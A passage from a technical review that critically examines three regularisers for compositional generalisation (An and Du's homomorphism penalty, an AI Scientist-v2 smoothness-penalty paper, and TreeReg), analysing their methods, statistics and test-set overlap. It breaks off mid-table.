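1. Before training starts, collect a fixed pool of pairs such as "jump" and "jump twice" from the training commands.
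2. At each training step, draw an ordinary batch of commands and compute the cross-entropy.
3. Draw a small batch of pairs from the pool and run it through the network in an additional forward pass.
4. At layer 2, take the vectors for the verb and the modifier, and average them to get the target. Give the same two vectors to the operator for that modifier, and compute the squared distance between its output and the target. Do the same at layer 4.
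5. Average the errors of the two layers, multiply by λ and add the result to the cross-entropy.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The last step of the published algorithm is written as an update to the transformer's weights only. An and Du describe the operators as learnable, so they presumably update the operators' weights at the same time. If the operators stayed at their random starting values, the penalty would pull the hidden states towards the output of an arbitrary function and would be a sham regulariser.

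### What the diagnostic experiments found

An and Du varied the depth of the network, the number of verbs per training command and the amount of noise. The noise was meaningless words inserted at random places in the training commands, as in "foo jump bar thrice then look baz", which did not change the correct output. They trained five networks with different random seeds in each condition. The test commands contained no noise and had 5 to 12 verbs, with 200 commands for each number of verbs.

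| Condition | Modifier error | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | varies by about 0.001 | about 40–60% |
| At most one verb per training command | 0.015–0.018 | 35–47% |
| At most two, three or four verbs | 0.005–0.007 | 40–60% |
| No noise words | about 0.002 | about 47% |
| 15 noise words | about 0.012 | about 42% |

Depth hardly affected the error or the accuracy. Going from one verb to two improved both, but further verbs added little. As noise increased, accuracy fell steadily and the modifier error rose, while the sequence error stayed roughly constant.

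The comparison between training on one verb and on up to two is less informative than it looks. An and Du attribute the one-verb networks' low accuracy to the absence of connectors from their training data, since a one-verb command doesn't need "then". But the error that rose in these networks was the modifier error, and their training data included modifiers. The amount of data may be a simpler explanation. With the four verbs and two modifiers that the paper gives as examples, there are only 12 one-verb commands, compared with 156 commands of up to two verbs. A smaller dataset could reduce accuracy and also leave fewer examples for fitting the operators.

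The absolute error values also need caution. Both the coverage and noise experiments include four-layer networks trained without noise on commands with up to two verbs, but the modifier error of these networks is 0.005–0.007 in one experiment and about 0.002 in the other. The gap may come from how An and Du averaged over layers, but it is about half as large as the whole effect of noise.

#### What the R² of 0.73 means

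The headline correlation comes from the noise experiment alone. An and Du plotted mean accuracy at each noise level against mean modifier error and fitted a quadratic and a cubic, both of which gave R² = 0.73. Fitting curves is not a serious problem in itself. If they plotted all 16 noise levels, a quadratic fitted to unrelated numbers would reach an R² of only about 0.13 on average, and adjusting for the extra parameters lowers 0.73 to about 0.69.

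The more serious problem is that increasing the noise, which An and Du controlled, both raised the modifier error and lowered accuracy. Almost anything else that changes steadily with noise, such as the average length of the training commands, would also have correlated with accuracy. The number of noise words alone ranks the conditions correctly by accuracy, without any measurement inside the network.

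A fairer test would compare networks trained with the same amount of noise. If those with lower homomorphism error were also more accurate, the error would help predict accuracy even when the noise level is known. An and Du have some data for this because they trained five networks at each noise level, but their published correlation uses the average at each level, which removes the differences between those networks.

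#### What the test measures

The test commands differ from the training commands mainly in length. In the noise experiment, a training command without noise has at most five words, as in "jump twice then look thrice", and its output has at most six actions. A test command has at least nine words. One with 12 verbs can have up to 35 words and an output of up to 36 actions, assuming at most one modifier per verb. Unlike SCAN, the test set is not described as containing particular pairs withheld from training, such as "jump twice".

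Length is a separate difficulty. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), transformers trained on SCAN do well on its ordinary split but fail on longer commands and new templates. Fu and Liu found that even within SCAN's length test, the accuracy of their language models generally declined once outputs exceeded 26 actions. A network might handle "jump twice" correctly and still lose track of its position in a command with 12 verbs. The regulariser concerns how verbs combine with modifiers, which the networks could already learn from their training commands, so it is not an obvious remedy for failures on long commands.

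Inserting noise words also makes the training commands longer, so a network trained with noise has seen familiar words at later positions than one trained without it. This could help with long test commands even while the noise does harm in other ways.

An and Du's accuracy scores seem too high for their definition of OOD accuracy, which is the average percentage of output sequences that the network predicts correctly. The one-verb networks were trained without "then" or any output of more than three actions, yet they scored 35–47% on commands with at least five verbs. The score may instead give credit for each correct action, perhaps with the network given the correct earlier actions as it predicts the next one.

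If so, a network could score well without composing anything. When the correct output is "jump jump look look look", a network that always repeats the previous action gets three of the last four actions right. If plain verbs, "twice" and "thrice" were equally common, it would be right at least half the time over a long output, which is about the accuracy the trained networks reached. Giving credit only when the whole output is correct would remove this doubt.

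### What happened when they trained on the error

For the intervention, An and Du repeated the noise experiment with the regulariser and compared each regularised network with the plain network that had the same seed, noise level and other training settings. This is a good design because differences in the starting weights and training data largely cancel out.

The modifier error fell (p = 0.00011), as did the sequence error (p = 0.001), which the regulariser did not target. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose (p = 0.023). The paper's plot shows that nearly all the regularised networks had lower error and higher accuracy than their plain counterparts.

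An and Du do not state the average gain in accuracy, but the noise experiment suggests its rough size. In that experiment, 15 noise words lowered the plain networks' accuracy by only about five percentage points. If the regulariser works by undoing the damage from noise, the average gain can hardly exceed that and is probably smaller. The gain could be larger if the regulariser also helps in some other way.

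If the test used one average difference per seed, there were five pairs, and p = 0.023 corresponds to a mean gain of about 3.6 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly a quarter of the observed gain to 1.8 times that gain. For example, an observed gain of two points would be consistent with a true gain of 0.5 to 3.5 points. So there is reasonable evidence that the regulariser helped in this setting, but very little evidence about how much it helped.

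Unequal tuning may also have affected the comparison. An and Du chose layers 2 and 4 because this "empirically balances expressivity and stability", which suggests that they tried other layers too. They don't give the value of λ or explain how they chose it. Because training stopped early when the validation loss stopped improving, the regularised networks may have trained for longer or shorter than the plain ones.

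### Why the penalty may not constrain the network

Even a large, well-measured gain would establish only the penalty's total effect. The gain could be attributed to compositional structure only if the penalty favoured hidden states with that structure over those without it. As An and Du define it, the penalty doesn't do this once the operator has learned a simple rule.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, where "jump" is (3, 1) and "twice" is (0, 1). The target for "jump twice" is their average, (1.5, 1). The operator receives all four numbers, (3, 1, 0, 1), and can produce the target by averaging the first with the third and the second with the fourth.

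Now take a network with arbitrary hidden states, in which "jump" is (−7, 2) and "twice" is (4, 10). The target is (−1.5, 6). The operator receives (−7, 2, 4, 10), and the same averaging rule gives (−1.5, 6). The error is again zero. In general, the operator

⋆(h_e, h_m) = ½h_e + ½h_m

has zero error for every possible pair of vectors, because this is also the definition of the target. It is a fixed linear map, and a neural network with two layers can compute it exactly if it has enough hidden units (two for each of the 128 outputs are sufficient with the common ReLU activation). Once the operator has learned it, the penalty is zero and puts no pressure on the transformer at any value of λ.

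*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) points out that the homomorphism condition is a constraint only if the parts are fixed in advance. If both the parts and the operator can be chosen freely, every representation counts as compositional. The paper adds that a word's vector in a transformer depends on the rest of the text, so "car" has no fixed vector. In An and Du's equations, the vectors for the parts come from inside the phrase, and the phrase's vector is defined as their average.

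The error can be informative even when the operator receives both parts. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for phrases made of a modifier and a noun. Its operator also receives two vectors, but the encoder (a network that turns a text into one vector) processes the modifier, the noun and the whole phrase separately. The words in "red car" can affect each other inside the encoder, so the vector for the phrase need not be any simple function of the vectors for "red" and "car", and the error therefore measures something about the encoder.

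An and Du's regulariser would also be non-trivial if the operator's input vector for "twice" came from running "twice" through the network alone, while the target used the vector for "twice" after "jump". The operator would then have to predict how reading "jump" changes the vector for "twice". The equations use the same symbol for both vectors, which implies they are identical. An and Du's code could differ from the equations, so this criticism applies to the method as published.

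#### The diagnostic has a different weakness

The modifier error in the diagnostic experiments is harder to reduce, because its definition gives the operator only the vector for the verb. Suppose the vector for "walk" is (1, 1), and the vector for "twice" after it is sometimes (0, 1) and sometimes (2, 5), depending on which noise words are nearby. The targets, each the mean of the two words' vectors, are then (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3). An operator that receives only (1, 1) must produce the same output in both cases. The best output is (1, 2), which leaves a squared distance of 1.25 from each target. An operator that also received the vector for "twice" could match both targets exactly.

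This difference could explain why noise affected one measure and not the other. An and Du conclude that noise disrupts modifiers but leaves sequences comparatively intact. However, the sequence operator always receives the vectors of both parts, and its target is their average, so averaging its inputs gives the right answer whatever the hidden states are. Any remaining error would mostly reflect how well each family of operator can fit an average, and there is no particular reason for that to change much with noise. The sequence error might therefore stay constant even if the network no longer handled "then" correctly.

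A low modifier error is also weak evidence of composition. If a network's vector for "twice" is always (0, 1), whatever comes before it, then the target is half the verb's vector plus (0, 0.5), which a linear operator with a constant term can compute exactly. The error is zero because the vector for "twice" contains no information about the verb. Ordinary word embeddings, the fixed vectors that a transformer looks up before its first layer, have this property (apart from any information about position). They would get a nearly perfect score even though the network had not yet combined any words.

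Such a network could still produce the right output by attending to both "jump" and "twice" when it generates each action. But the composition would then happen at the output positions, where neither error measures hidden states.

### Other explanations for the gain

The measured error fell very reliably when the penalty was added. If the operator can satisfy the penalty by averaging, the penalty alone should not have lowered the error. One possible reason it fell is that the hidden states shrank.

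At the start of training, the operator has not yet learned to average. A neural network with small random weights typically produces outputs close to zero, so the penalty is at first roughly the squared size of the target. The transformer can reduce the penalty by shrinking its hidden states, and some of this shrinkage may remain after the operator has learned to average.

Halving every hidden state divides a squared error by four. An error of 0.012, the level with 15 noise words, would become 0.003, almost as low as in networks trained without noise. Later layers can double their weights to compensate. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, but a learned scaling factor usually follows it, and training can reduce that factor.

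Shrinking would also explain why the sequence error fell, because smaller hidden states reduce both errors with no change in structure. An and Du take the fall as a sign that better structure for modifiers can spread to sequences, which is also possible. Dividing each error by the variance of the target vectors would distinguish the two explanations, because shrinking reduces the error and the variance by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

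The regulariser may also have helped networks ignore noise. An and Du leave noise words out of the pool of pairs, so the regulariser contains information the plain networks don't get about which words matter. If the code does constrain the hidden states, for example by using the operator with one input, the network can reduce the penalty by keeping the vector for "twice" the same whatever noise words surround it. That could raise accuracy in noisy training without improving how the network combines verbs and modifiers. If the regulariser also raises the accuracy of networks trained without noise, filtering out noise can't be the whole explanation.

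Finally, the extra loss could help in some general way unrelated to composition. An and Du can't rule this out, because they report no sham regulariser, no range of values for λ and no attempt to raise the error. They did check that the error fell, but their measure was closely related to the training penalty, which makes this a weak manipulation check.

### The stated limits and the missing runs

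An and Du acknowledge that their data are artificial and strictly compositional, whereas real language has ambiguity, dependence on context and irregular constructions. Their transformers are also very small, and they leave open how homomorphism error behaves in large pretrained models, where scale alone may overcome some compositional failures. They suggest measuring the error on natural-language benchmarks and studying how it changes with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

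Mohr and colleagues found that a single training signal can help with one kind of composition and harm another, which gives a reason to expect complications in natural language. To give expressions with the same meaning similar vectors, they trained an encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions, rather than on their version of the error. The encoder got better at phrases in which the modifier narrows down the noun, as in "red car", but worse at other types, including those in which the modifier can cancel the noun, as in "fake gun". An and Du's experiment could not have revealed such a conflict, because its modifiers all repeat an action.

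But testing the doubts about the regulariser itself doesn't require natural language or larger models. The quickest check is to freeze an untrained transformer, which has learned nothing about verbs or modifiers, and train only the regulariser's operators. If the error drops to nearly zero, the penalty does not distinguish compositional hidden states from random ones. An and Du have released their code, so anyone can run this check on the regulariser they used.

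If the penalty fails the check, it needs a new target. The network could process "jump", "twice" and "jump twice" separately, and the operator could predict the vector at "twice" in the full phrase from the vectors for the two single words. Researchers should fit the operator on some verbs and measure its error on others. Otherwise, with four verbs and two modifiers, the operator could easily memorise an answer for each pair. They should also divide the error by the variance of the targets, so that shrinking the hidden states doesn't make the error look smaller.

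The new regulariser would then need two controls. One uses the same loss but mismatches the phrases, so that the operator has to predict, for example, the vector for "look thrice" from "jump" and "twice". The mismatches should vary at random, because a consistent swap would be a rule the network could learn. The other control is a plain penalty on the size of the hidden states. If either control improves accuracy as much as the real regulariser, compositional structure is not the reason for the gain. Each loss also needs testing at several values of λ.

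The evaluation should test recombination and length separately. One test could use word pairs withheld from training, such as "jump twice", in commands no longer than the training commands. A second could use longer commands made only of familiar pairs. A regulariser for modifiers should help mainly on the first test. If it helps only on the second, it is probably not working as An and Du intended.

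All this would take little computing time. An and Du ran all their experiments in about 30 minutes on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 8 GB of memory. If those experiments covered every noise level, An and Du trained around 230 networks, at about eight seconds each. At that rate, testing three kinds of loss at five values of λ, together with plain networks, would take about two hours with 20 seeds and three levels of noise.

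## A smoothness penalty on an LSTM that brought no gain

*Compositional Regularization* (2025) reports that a penalty meant to encourage compositional representations did not improve accuracy, and concludes that such regularisation may not be enough. This null result is as hard to interpret as the gain from An and Du's regulariser, which is hard to credit to compositional structure. The penalty does not reward compositional structure, the code applied it to a different part of the network from the one described in the paper, and nearly all the test expressions were probably in the training data.

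An AI system, The AI Scientist-v2, came up with the paper's idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Its developers, at the company Sakana AI and several universities, chose three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave this one 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two papers scored below it. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the workshop encourages negative results, and the developers withdrew the paper after review, as they had agreed beforehand.

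### The penalty and the reported result

The network reads an arithmetic expression such as "3+4" and outputs a number. An embedding layer looks up a vector for each symbol, an LSTM with 64 hidden units reads these vectors in order, and a final layer turns the last hidden state into the answer. The task loss is the squared error of the answer, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true value.

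The paper defines the penalty as the mean squared difference between successive hidden states:

penalty = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The stated reason for the penalty is that discouraging large changes in the hidden state should lead to additive representations, "which are a simple form of compositionality".

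The networks were trained on 1,000 random expressions for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and tested on 200. The paper lists λ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, but the developers' margin notes give 0.01 in place of 0.3 and 0.7. Test accuracy reached about 84% without the penalty. Larger values of λ lowered the penalty and slightly raised the training loss, while test accuracy stayed level or fell. The paper shows this only in plots. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of items alone, so a small gain or loss would be hard to detect.

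The paper also reports that networks did worse on more complex expressions, with or without the penalty. It mentions nesting, but the developers note that the data had none. In their published code, every expression has two digits and one operator, and greater complexity means only more kinds of operator. Adding multiplication to addition raises the largest possible answer from 18 to 81 while the tolerance stays at 0.5, which makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to composition.

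### What the penalty rewards

A network that evaluates "3 + 4 × 2" correctly might store three numbers in its hidden state: the sum of the finished terms, the current term, and a marker that is 1 when a multiplication still needs its second number.

| Symbol read | Hidden state | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 3, 0) | – |
| + | (3, 0, 0) | 18 |
| 4 | (3, 4, 0) | 16 |
| × | (3, 4, 1) | 1 |
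| 2 | (3, 8, 0) | 17 |

The answer is the sum of the first two numbers, 3 + 8 = 11. The squared changes add up to 52, so the penalty is 52 / 4 = 13.

A network that reads "3", moves to (0, 3, 0) and stays there has zero penalty, even though it ignores "+ 4 × 2" and must give the same answer to "3 + 4 × 2" as to "3 × 9". A network that stays in one fixed state for all expressions also has zero penalty, and it ignores even the first digit. The task loss works against this collapse, but the penalty itself is always lower when the network ignores new symbols than when it combines them with earlier ones. Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), a blog post by an outside researcher, makes the same objection that a constant hidden state satisfies the penalty, although a compositional output has to depend on the inputs.

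The argument about additive representations also fails. In an additive representation, each symbol adds its own fixed vector to the state, so reading "4" changes the state by the same amount in "3+4" and in "7+4". A penalty that encouraged additivity would compare those two changes, but this one measures only the size of each change. If the states were perfectly additive, the penalty would equal the average squared length of the vectors added after the first symbol, and it would be zero only if those symbols added nothing.

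Additive states would also be the wrong target, because addition doesn't depend on order and a purely additive network could not distinguish "7−2" from "2−7". Kharitonov and Baroni had already shown, using hand-designed codes, that structure that doesn't match the task can ruin generalisation.

Idle Words gives one reason why smoothness might matter. In an idiom such as "raining cats and dogs", the meaning does not come from the separate words, so the hidden state may have to shift suddenly at the end, and a smoothness penalty would discourage that shift. But arithmetic has no idioms, and discouraging one kind of non-compositional behaviour doesn't make a network combine parts correctly.

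Years earlier, *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (Merity, McCann and Socher, 2017) had used almost the same penalty for a different purpose, to reduce overfitting. It penalised the distance between successive hidden states of LSTM language models. On a standard set of news text, perplexity (roughly, the number of likely candidates for the next word) fell from 78.4 without the penalty to 74.1 at the best penalty strength, then rose again at a higher strength. A simpler penalty on the size of the hidden states did slightly better, at 73.0. *Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations* (Krueger and Memisevic, 2015) penalised changes in the length of the hidden-state vector. This helped one type of recurrent network handle sequences much longer than those in training, because its activations no longer grew exponentially.

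So smoothness penalties can improve a network, even on longer inputs than it was trained on, for reasons unrelated to compositional structure. A gain in the arithmetic experiment would therefore not have been good evidence for compositional structure.

### The code penalised the embeddings

According to the developers' technical report (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the code computed the penalty on the LSTM's input embeddings, not on its hidden states. The embedding of "4" is the same in every expression, so it can't show what "4" has been combined with. A penalty on the embeddings therefore cannot directly reward the network for combining parts well.

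In a two-digit expression, each pair of neighbouring symbols is a digit and an operator. The penalty therefore pulls the vectors for digits and operators together, such as those for "3" and "+". If the penalty fell to zero, all the symbols would have the same vector, and the network could not tell "3+4" from "9×8".

The network can lower this penalty, like An and Du's, by shrinking its vectors and enlarging the weights applied to them, which leaves every answer unchanged. This may partly explain why the penalty fell at higher λ while accuracy changed so little.

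The paper never measures compositional structure independently of the penalty. It calls the penalty the "compositional loss" and takes a lower value as a sign that the regulariser "effectively enforces compositionality". It also infers from the plain network's steady penalty that this network had not developed compositional representations. The developers reject both inferences. They recommend testing directly whether the regulariser induces such representations, for example with linear probes, which are simple models trained to read specific information from a network's vectors.

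The system's original plan was better than the experiment it ran. The plan included SCAN, COGS, machine translation, measures of compositionality and comparisons with other methods, none of which appear in the finished paper.

### The test expressions were not new

The paper describes its test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training", but the code draws the training and test sets at random from the same pool and never removes duplicates. The digits 1 to 9 and two operators give only 162 possible expressions (9 × 9 × 2), fewer than the 1,000 training examples.

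Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, generated such data ten times and reported that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true figure should be about 99.8%, because the chance that a particular expression never appears in 1,000 training draws is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The 57% probably comes from counting repeated test items only once, since 200 draws from 162 expressions give about 115 distinct ones, and 115 / 200 is 57.5%. Even with all four operators, about 95% of test items would also be in the training set.

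The 84% is therefore mainly accuracy on expressions the network had trained on, and the remaining errors are mostly failures to fit the training data. A regulariser that improved generalisation to new combinations would barely raise the score, because the test contained almost none. But a penalty that makes the training data harder to fit would lower it.

The developers' re-runs also suggest that the difficulty was fitting the training data. When they repeated the experiment with the numbers 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, the plain LSTM's accuracy dropped from 85% to 0%. This version has only 100 expressions per operator, so if they again drew 1,000 training examples, more than 90% of the test items would still have appeared in training. An LSTM with an attention layer scored 100% on the small numbers and 56% on the larger ones.

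That comparison reveals another error in the paper, which describes the attention model as similar to the plain LSTM even though the paper's plot shows that model reaching 100% accuracy. The paper then infers that the difficulty lies elsewhere, perhaps in "deeper architectural limitations". It also says that larger embeddings did not consistently help, but the developers read the plot as showing an improvement that levels off. In both cases, the paper attributes the results to a failure of composition, whereas the plots suggest that a more capable network simply fitted the data better.

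The paper also has less serious faults. It credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, and one caption describes a plot of validation loss as accuracy. Of the two workshop reviewers whose reviews the developers published, one asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work and the other asked for experiments on other tasks. Neither mentioned the overlap, which the paper's description of the test set conceals. The developers rated the paper 5 out of 10, a borderline accept for a workshop, while Idle Words gave it 2. The lower score seems more accurate for the evidence about compositional structure, since neither the penalty nor the test was suited to the question.

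### What a null result can show

A null result is evidence that compositional structure doesn't help only to the extent that there is reason to believe the regulariser produced it.

A null result is strong evidence against a benefit from compositional structure only if the regulariser was likely to produce that structure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that compositional structure improves generalisation. The experiment detects a gain 90% of the time if the structure is present and helps, and reports a false gain 5% of the time otherwise. If the regulariser is certain to produce the structure, a null result should lower the researcher's estimate from 50% to about 10%. If the regulariser has only a 5% chance of producing it, the same result should lower the estimate to about 49%.

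The arithmetic experiment resembles the second case. The overlap weakens it further, because the 90% chance of detecting a real gain assumes that the test consists of new combinations. The paper acknowledges, as one possible explanation, that its measure may not match the kind of compositionality that generalisation requires. That explanation undermines its broader conclusion about the difficulty of "enforcing compositional structures", since there is no evidence that the experiment enforced any.

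Making neighbouring embeddings more alike did not help a small LSTM fit simple arithmetic, which is some evidence against using the penalty for that purpose.

A more informative experiment would take little compute. The researcher could withhold 40 of the 162 expressions from training, while keeping every digit on both sides of both operators in the training set, and test only on those 40. The penalty would need to target a structure suited to arithmetic, and the researcher would need to check with a separate measure on the withheld expressions that this structure had become stronger. If accuracy then stayed the same over many random seeds and several values of λ, and the network still fit its training data, that would be evidence that this kind of structure does not help with this task.

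## TreeReg: parse trees imposed on hidden states

TreeReg is a regulariser that trains a few attention heads of a language model to reflect the parse tree of each sentence. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) report that it greatly improves small models' performance on tests of grammar. Their experiments are more informative than those on An and Du's regulariser or the smoothness penalty, because a network can't satisfy TreeReg by averaging, shrinking its vectors or ignoring its input. They also trained a model on random trees as a control. The results suggest that much of the gain depends on correct trees, but they don't show that the gain comes from tree-shaped hidden states.

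### From a parse tree to a loss

TreeReg needs a constituency parse of each training sentence, which an automatic parser can supply. The parse divides the sentence into phrases and each phrase into two smaller parts. In "he is very happy now", for example, the phrase "is very happy" divides into "is" and "very happy". The loss is lower when this division is easier to recover from the hidden states.

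The language model reads from left to right, so its vector at each word can carry information about that word and all earlier ones. Nandi and colleagues use the vector at a phrase's last word to represent the phrase. They join the outputs of a few attention heads in one layer into one vector per word, and work with vectors of length one.

The idea comes from tree projections, which treat a phrase as a unit if the surrounding words make little difference to its vector. Measuring that directly takes extra passes through the network, which would slow training down. TreeReg therefore uses a cheaper criterion and counts two vectors as independent if they are perpendicular. For two vectors x and y of length one,

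orth(x, y) = x − (x·y)y

is the part of x that remains after removing everything that points along y. If the cosine between them is c, the length of this part is √(1 − c²). A cosine of 0.6 gives an orthogonal part of 0.8, identical vectors give 0, and perpendicular vectors give 1.

The independence score of a phrase that runs from word i to word j is

score(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

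The first term compares the phrase's vector with the vector just before the phrase, and the second compares it with the vector just after. Suppose the orthogonal parts in "he is very happy now" are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| he, is | is, very | is, happy | happy, now | he, very | very, happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

There are two ways to split "is very happy", and the score of a split is the sum of the independence scores of its two parts:

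- For the correct split, "is" scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and "very happy" scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which makes 3.0.
- For the wrong split, "is very" scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and "happy" scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which makes 2.5.

TreeReg then treats the choice of split as a classification problem and applies cross-entropy:

loss = log(e^3.0 + e^2.5) − 3.0 ≈ 0.47

This is the loss of a classifier that gives the correct split a probability of 62%. If training widened the gap between the two scores from 0.5 to 2, the loss would fall to 0.13.

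The same calculation applies to every phrase of three or more words. This sentence has three such phrases: "is very happy", "he is very happy" and the whole sentence. TreeReg adds their losses to the ordinary language-modelling loss. Nandi and colleagues say that the regulariser weight can generally stay at 1 because both losses are cross-entropies, but they report no comparison of different weights. They usually apply TreeReg once every ten training steps. Applying it this often to a quarter of the attention heads increases training time by about 25%, not counting the parsing.

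Shrinking the hidden states doesn't reduce this loss, since only their directions matter. Collapsing them all to the same vector doesn't help either, because every split would then score zero and the loss for "is very happy" would be log 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as for a random guess. To get a lower loss, the network must arrange its vectors according to where phrases begin and end.

However, perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other in the ordinary sense. Suppose the vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) at "he" and (0, 1, 0, 0) at "she", and the vector for "very happy" is (0, 0, 1, 0) after "he is" and (0, 0, 0, 1) after "she is". The phrase's vector is perpendicular to the pronoun's in both sentences, yet you can tell from it which pronoun came before. TreeReg also doesn't require the vector for "very happy" to be any particular function of the vectors for "very" and "happy". It makes phrase boundaries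 visible in the angles between hidden states, which is a weaker property than the algebraic rule.

### Tense inflection and question formation

Nandi and colleagues first trained four-layer transformers on two artificial tasks. In tense inflection, the network must rewrite a past-tense sentence, such as "my quail upon my peacocks remembered her unicorns", in the present tense. The correct verb is "remembers", which agrees with "quail" rather than the nearer noun "peacocks". In question formation, the network must turn "my raven that doesn't sleep does change" into "does my raven that doesn't sleep change?" The usual training examples also fit simpler but wrong rules, such as moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the test shows which rule the network learned.

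TreeReg acted on two of the eight heads in the second layer, once every 20 steps. With four random seeds per condition, the average test accuracies were:

| Task | Plain | TreeReg | Best plain run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense inflection | 47.2 ± 16.7 | 90.4 ± 6.3 | 71.1 |
| Question formation | 42.1 ± 15.4 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 66.9 |

These effects are very large, and four seeds are enough to establish them. If the ± values are standard deviations, even the worst TreeReg run on tense inflection must have scored above 80%, well ahead of the best plain run. Accuracy also settled much sooner with TreeReg on question formation, after 43,000 steps on average instead of 460,000, but only slightly sooner on tense inflection (391,000 steps instead of 427,000).

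The parses supply the information that the training examples lack. A bracket around "my raven that doesn't sleep" shows the network where the subject ends, and therefore which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. The result shows that a network can learn a grammatical rule from a loss on its hidden states, but not that tree-shaped states are better than other ways of providing the same information. Nandi and colleagues report no sham control for these two tasks.

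### Language models

The next experiments used real text. Nandi and colleagues trained 16-layer models from scratch on about 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from BLLIP, a collection of parsed news articles. They applied TreeReg to two of the eight heads at layer 12. In two further settings, they trained a model on Wikipedia text (WikiText) while TreeReg used the BLLIP parses. In one of these, they also trained the model to predict the BLLIP text. Finally, they continued training Sheared Llama, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, on BLLIP.

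Each cell below gives the plain model's result first and the TreeReg model's second. Lower perplexity is better.

| Setting | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | Perplexity on the main training source | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLLIP, from scratch | 71.9 → 80.0 | 72.2 → 74.8 | 21.6 → 22.3 | 49.1 → 44.6 |
| WikiText only | 69.4 → 73.7 | 71.0 → 72.5 | 17.5 → 17.8 | 331.5 → 411.1 |
| WikiText and BLLIP | 67.2 → 76.7 | 71.5 → 74.1 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 53.2 → 50.8 |
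| Sheared Llama, further training | 83.9 → 85.5 | 80.7 → 81.9 | 9.24 → 9.41 | 15.2 → 14.3 |

Grammar scores rose in every setting. The gain was much smaller for Sheared Llama, whose BLiMP score had already risen from 73.6 to 80.7 with ordinary further training on BLLIP. Nandi and colleagues suggest that it is harder to change how a model works internally after large-scale pretraining.

TreeReg made the models slightly worse at predicting text from their own training source in all four settings. On the Penn Treebank, the out-of-distribution test, it lowered perplexity by 9.2% for the model trained on BLLIP from scratch. But it raised perplexity by 24% in the WikiText-only setting, where the model was never trained to predict the parsed text. Nandi and colleagues think the hidden states that TreeReg acts on were not trained enough in that setting. The models with and without TreeReg both predicted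 Penn Treebank text poorly there.

The Penn Treebank result provides little evidence about compositional generalisation. BLLIP and the standard Penn Treebank test set both consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the late 1980s, so they may differ more in formatting than in language. Like SyntaxGym and BLiMP, the test set was not designed around new combinations of familiar parts.

#### How reliable the gains are

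Outside the two artificial tasks, every result is a single value with no measure of spread, apparently from one training run. There is some indirect evidence that the largest gain, on SyntaxGym, is real. Nandi and colleagues repeated the BLLIP experiment with TreeReg at seven different layers and on two, four or all eight heads. Nearly all of these 21 models beat the model without TreeReg on both SyntaxGym and Penn Treebank perplexity. The couple of exceptions applied TreeReg to four heads at layers 4 and 6. Results generally improved with depth up to layer 12 and then got worse.

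The same experiment suggests that the estimate of 80.0 is somewhat too high. Layer 12 with two heads was the best of the 21 settings on SyntaxGym itself, while the plain model's score apparently comes from one run. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 21 equally good settings would beat their average by about 1.9 points.

The BLiMP gain is less certain. With 67,000 sentence pairs, the choice of items adds little noise, but small changes in training can shift the result a lot. Nandi and colleagues replaced the orthogonal part in the score with the negative absolute cosine. Both measures rank pairs of vectors in the same order, with perpendicular pairs highest, yet the BLiMP score fell to 70.6, below the plain model's. Either the exact shape of the penalty is very important or the BLiMP score varies by several points from run to run.

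Models trained with TreeReg also appear to need less training data. A model trained with TreeReg on half of BLLIP scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than a plain model trained on the full dataset. Parses for only 1% of the text were enough for a TreeReg model to beat the plain model.

#### Fine-tuning for inference

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nandi and colleagues fine-tuned Sheared Llama on MultiNLI, a large general dataset, and then tested it on two harder ones. The first, MoNLI, tests negation. "The man does not own a mammal" implies "The man does not own a dog", whereas without the negation, "The man owns a dog" implies "The man owns a mammal".

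| Model | MultiNLI (matched) | MoNLI | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.5 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.9 | 1.9 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning with TreeReg | 68.1 | 43.5 | 45.8 |

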